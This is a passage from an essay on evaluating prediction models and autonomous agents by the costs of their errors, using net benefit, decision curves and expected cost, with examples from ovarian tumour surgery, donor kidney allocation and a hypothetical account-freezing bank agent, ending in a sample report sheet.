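Van Calster and colleagues demonstrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between conservative and advanced surgery, commonly choosing advanced surgery when the estimate is 10% or higher. In a study of 894 women, it flagged 578, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour, and it missed 20 malignancies. Its accuracy was 79%. Its probabilities were too low on average, so the researchers corrected them. The corrected model missed fewer cancers but flagged more women with benign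 tumours for advanced surgery, so sensitivity rose and accuracy fell. That trade-off is right when a missed cancer is nine times as bad as unnecessary surgery.

Even before the correction, ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44 at the 10% threshold, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery. That difference is equivalent to sparing about 13 women in every 100 an unnecessary operation without missing any more cancers. It looks small because net benefit is measured in true positives.

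The area under the curve and calibration can each mislead on their own. Dividing every probability by ten leaves the area unchanged, but, as Vickers and colleagues point out, a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would then be told 4% and might decline a biopsy. In Yu and colleagues' study of river temperatures, a more elaborate estimate of the model's errors ranked them better than plain confidence did (an area of 0.889 against 0.869). Yet decisions based on it cost more, the equivalent of 0.57 reviews a day instead of 0.42, which only a measure that includes costs could show.

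Research practice differs greatly from the guidance. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to classify the measures in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, a large machine learning conference and one on fairness and accountability, where more than half of the papers used it. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score.

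The medical guidance needs one change for agents, which is to include the two error rates in the core set of measures. Van Calster and colleagues treat sensitivity, specificity and PPV as optional, which makes sense for a model that gives a doctor a probability and leaves the decision to the doctor. An agent has already applied a threshold. If it returns only a decision, nobody outside the developer can draw its ROC curve or calibration plot, so a deployer has only the two error rates to judge it by.

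### Objections to net benefit

Net benefit assumes that errors do the same harm in every case. *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (Kerr, Brown and colleagues, 2016) shows how this can mislead. In its constructed example, a population consists of two groups with thresholds of 40% and 60%, and two models have nearly identical decision curves for the whole population. On the overall curve, one model's net benefit is 0.196 at the first group's threshold and 0.134 at the second's, but its true net benefit is 0.143 in the first group and 0.191 in the second. The overall curve therefore makes the model look better for the first group, although it actually serves the second group better. A bank with both personal and business customers should calculate net benefit separately for each, since freezing a payroll account does far more harm than freezing a savings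 account.

Kerr and colleagues also warn against using the curve to choose a threshold. The threshold expresses how bad the errors are, and net benefit usually falls as the threshold rises. A bank that picks a lower threshold to get a higher net benefit is therefore assuming that wrongful freezes hurt its customers less, which doesn't make them better off.

According to *Decision curve analysis revisited*, the size of the difference between two models also depends on which outcome counts as positive. Swapping the classes never changes which model is better, but it changes the unit from true positives to true negatives. Converting the difference to money makes its size the same either way. The account-freezing agent's loss per million accounts is $1,008,000, whether counted as 1,008 true positives at $1,000 each or as 5,040 wrongful freezes at $200 each.

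Researchers disagree about whether net benefit needs a confidence interval. Vickers and colleagues argue that a rational decision-maker picks the option with the best expected result, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Someone hurrying home should take the bus that averages 30 minutes rather than the one that averages 35, even if the data leave some doubt. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty. For agents, Hoessly's advice is better because the deployer usually has a third option, keeping human approval while collecting more data. An interval shows whether more data could change the answer, and Vickers and colleagues accept that intervals can help in deciding whether more research is needed.

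A more serious limitation is that past records can't show what happens once people or agents act on a model's output. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) found that a model can keep good discrimination and calibration after deployment while making patients worse off. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients do badly and the prediction looks correct. A bank could make a similar mistake by counting every customer who doesn't complain about a frozen account as a confirmed fraudster, when some may be honest customers who gave up. The bank needs to investigate the frozen accounts and, ideally, compare losses and complaints between branches that use the agent and branches that don't.

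### Reporting cost for donor kidneys

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, October 2026) is an example of reporting based on the consequences of errors. Almost three in ten of the kidneys that US surgeons removed from deceased donors in 2023 never reached a recipient. Organizations offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority, and it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept. They can offer a hard-to-place kidney out of sequence, but this passes over patients with higher priority. The researchers trained models on past offers to predict whether a patient among the first 100 in the sequence would accept a kidney.

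They assigned a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the sequence and a penalty of β to needlessly taking an easy-to-place one out of it. They fixed seven values of β in advance, from 0.1 to 9, and charted the results across them rather than defending a single value. Their main tables use 0.5, which treats the risk of wasting a kidney as twice as bad as needlessly bypassing the sequence.

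At that value, ranking by accuracy puts the two simplest methods in the wrong order. Both use an existing donor risk score. One applies a fixed cutoff of 85%, and the other converts the score into a calibrated probability and applies the threshold that β implies. The published accuracy and cost imply roughly how many errors of each kind each method made.

| Per 1,000 kidneys | Hard-to-place kidneys kept in sequence | Easy kidneys taken out | Accuracy | Cost |
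|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | 234 | 22 | 74.4% | 245 |
| Calibrated score | 99 | 162 | 73.9% | 180 |

The fixed cutoff is slightly more accurate, but its weighted error total is 36% higher because nearly all its errors are of the more harmful kind. Readers who disagree about β can use the error counts to recalculate the totals. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the fixed cutoff would do slightly better, with a total of 256 against 261.

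Pollack and colleagues also report costs separately for cases of different difficulty, which shows differences that a single average would hide. Their system uses two simple models, each of which proposes an action only if its 99% interval for the probability of acceptance lies entirely on one side of the threshold. If neither model proposes an action, or they propose different ones, the system defers the case. It decided 93.5% of kidneys. The average cost per 1,000 was 143, but it was 114 where both models agreed and 287 or 267 where only one proposed an action.

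People could also review the cases that only one model could decide. If the harm from keeping one hard-to-place kidney in sequence counts as 1, deferring those cases would lower the total harm from 143 to 135 per 1,000 kidneys but raise the share deferred from 6.5% to 21%. Each extra review would prevent about 0.055, or an eighteenth, of that harm on average, so the extra reviews are worthwhile only if the burden of each is smaller than that. The study can't settle whether it is, because it leaves out the burden of review and uses another, more complex model as a stand-in for the human reviewers. Only the organizations placing the kidneys could supply figures for that burden and for how well human reviewers decide.

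### When nobody knows the costs

An agent that acts has a threshold for acting, and that threshold implies how bad a wrongful action is relative to a missed one. This is true even when deployers object, as they often do, that they can't put a number on the harm from a wrongful action. A bank that lets its agent freeze every flagged account is behaving as if a missed fraud were at least ten times as bad as a wrongful freeze. Vickers and colleagues similarly argue that a model can't be used to make decisions about patients if nobody can say whether a 40% risk of cancer is high or low.

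People who can't put a number on the harm of each error can often say how many errors of one kind they would accept to prevent one of the other. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer, which implies a threshold of 10%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the reverse calculation, in which a man who would accept a biopsy only at a risk of 20% or more regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A bank could ask its staff and a panel of customers how many honest people's accounts they would freeze to stop one typical fraud. An answer of five gives the threshold of 16.7%.

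People will choose different thresholds, so the report should cover the range. For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, and the model beat both blanket policies across that range. The next table makes the same comparison for the bank, assuming a fixed cost of $1,000 per missed fraud and a reviewer who is always right.

| Cost of a wrongful freeze | Agent, original threshold | Agent, stricter threshold | Review of every flag | Do nothing |
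|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $210 | $122 | $120 | $1,000 |
| $50 | $510 | $130 | $120 | $1,000 |
| $100 | $1,009 | $144 | $120 | $1,000 |
| $200 | $2,008 | $170 | $120 | $1,000 |
| $500 | $5,005 | $250 | $120 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | $382 | $120 | $1,000 |

All costs are per 1,000 accounts. The stricter threshold is better than both the original threshold and doing nothing across a fifty-fold range in the cost of a wrongful freeze. The bank needs a precise figure for that cost only if it is choosing between those two worse options. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares decision curves with *cost curves*, which show the same kind of information by plotting expected loss against the relative cost of the two errors.

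If buyers still want one number, the best candidate is expected cost per 1,000 cases, reported with its assumptions and the cost of the alternatives. For example, a report could say, "The agent's expected cost is $2,008 per 1,000 accounts, against $1,000 for doing nothing, if 1 account in 1,000 is fraudulent, a wrongful freeze costs $200 and a missed fraud costs $1,000." It also helps to give the fraud rate above which the agent would cost less than doing nothing, which is about 1 account in 500 under these assumptions.

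Flores and colleagues offer another single number, the average expected cost over a plausible range of cost ratios. It suits a developer choosing between models before knowing who will buy them, but it is less suitable for a particular buyer. If a wrongful freeze costs anywhere from $50 to $150, the original agent would halve the losses of a bank at the bottom of the range and raise those of a bank at the top by half. Its average cost is about $1,009 per 1,000 accounts, from which either bank could conclude that the agent makes almost no difference.

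### Where base rates could come from

A bank can estimate its fraud rate from past investigations, but a company deploying a new kind of agent has no such history. Developers can help because they see the ways many customers use their agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify actions that agents took through the company's programming interface. About 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% showed signs of some human involvement.

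At a rate of 0.8%, a million actions would include about 8,000 that nobody could undo. If 1 in 100 of those were unwarranted, the agent would make 80 irreversible mistakes. A deployer could start from such an estimate and replace it with figures from its own logs, which may be very different. For an agent that answers customers' emails, a large share of actions would be irreversible, but most would be harmless, so the rate of irreversible actions shouldn't be read as the rate of dangerous ones.

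Usage data can't show how many of an agent's actions were unwarranted unless somebody examines those actions. Developers would help deployers more if they had people review a random sample of actions and published the rate of unwarranted ones for each type of task.

### What laws and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act requires much less than this. Under Article 15, high-risk systems must be appropriately accurate, and their instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics. The act doesn't specify which metrics, and it leaves deployers to work out what they mean at their own base rates. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months for most of the high-risk uses the act lists. They might not apply to the bank's agent at all, because the act treats credit scoring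 as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests comes closer to describing what an evaluator should report. It recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity as both fractions and percentages, with 95% confidence intervals. The guidance isn't binding, and it covers only the evaluator's half of the report.

In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises that accuracy measures should consider false positive and false negative rates and how people and the system work together. It also advises that test sets should represent the expected conditions of use, and asks organizations to document the harm a system's errors could cause, financial or otherwise. The framework doesn't combine these into a single figure or say when an agent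 may act alone. In February 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which emphasizes making agents secure and able to work with one another.

### A report sheet for the account-freezing agent

The sheet below combines the evaluator's test on 20,000 accounts with the bank's figures. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the test, assuming the bank's figures are exact.

| Item | Value | Source |
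|---|---|---|
| Action | Freezes a customer's account without approval | Bank |
| Miss rate | 1.0% (100 of 10,000; 0.8% to 1.2%) | Evaluator |
| False positive rate | 1.0% (100 of 10,000; 0.8% to 1.2%) | Evaluator |
| Error rates at a stricter threshold | Misses 11.7%; false positives 0.03% (3 of 10,000; 0.01% to 0.09%) | Evaluator |
| Calibration | Holds where half of accounts are fraudulent; needs correcting elsewhere | Evaluator |
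| Fraud rate | 1 in 1,000, from confirmed cases; undiscovered fraud would raise it | Bank |
| Cost of a wrongful freeze | $200, of which the customer bears $190 | Bank |
| Cost of a missed fraud | $1,000 | Bank |
| Reversibility | Staff can lift a freeze; assumed lasting harm in 1 wrongful freeze in 1,000 | Bank |
| Human review | $10 a case; accuracy not yet measured | Bank |
| Action threshold | 16.7% | Calculated |
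| PPV | 9% (7.5% to 10.8%) | Calculated |
| False omission rate | 0.001% | Calculated |
| Net benefit | −1.0 true positives per 1,000 accounts | Calculated |
| Expected cost per 1,000 accounts | $2,008 ($1,650 to $2,440) | Calculated |
| Same, doing nothing | $1,000 | Calculated |
| Same, stricter threshold | About $140 to $290 | Calculated |
| Same, review of every flag | $120 if reviewers are always right; $419 if they are right 90% of the time | Calculated |
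| Serious harms | 10 per million accounts examined; 910 per million freezes | Calculated |
| When the agent would beat doing nothing | A wrongful freeze costs under $99, or over 1 in 500 accounts are fraudulent | Calculated |
| Decision | No freezes without approval at the original threshold | Bank |

What the bank should do instead depends on how accurate its reviewers are, and that figure is missing. Reviewing every flag costs less than the estimated $170 for the stricter threshold only if reviewers are right about more than 98% of the flagged accounts. The bank should therefore test its reviewers with planted cases before choosing.
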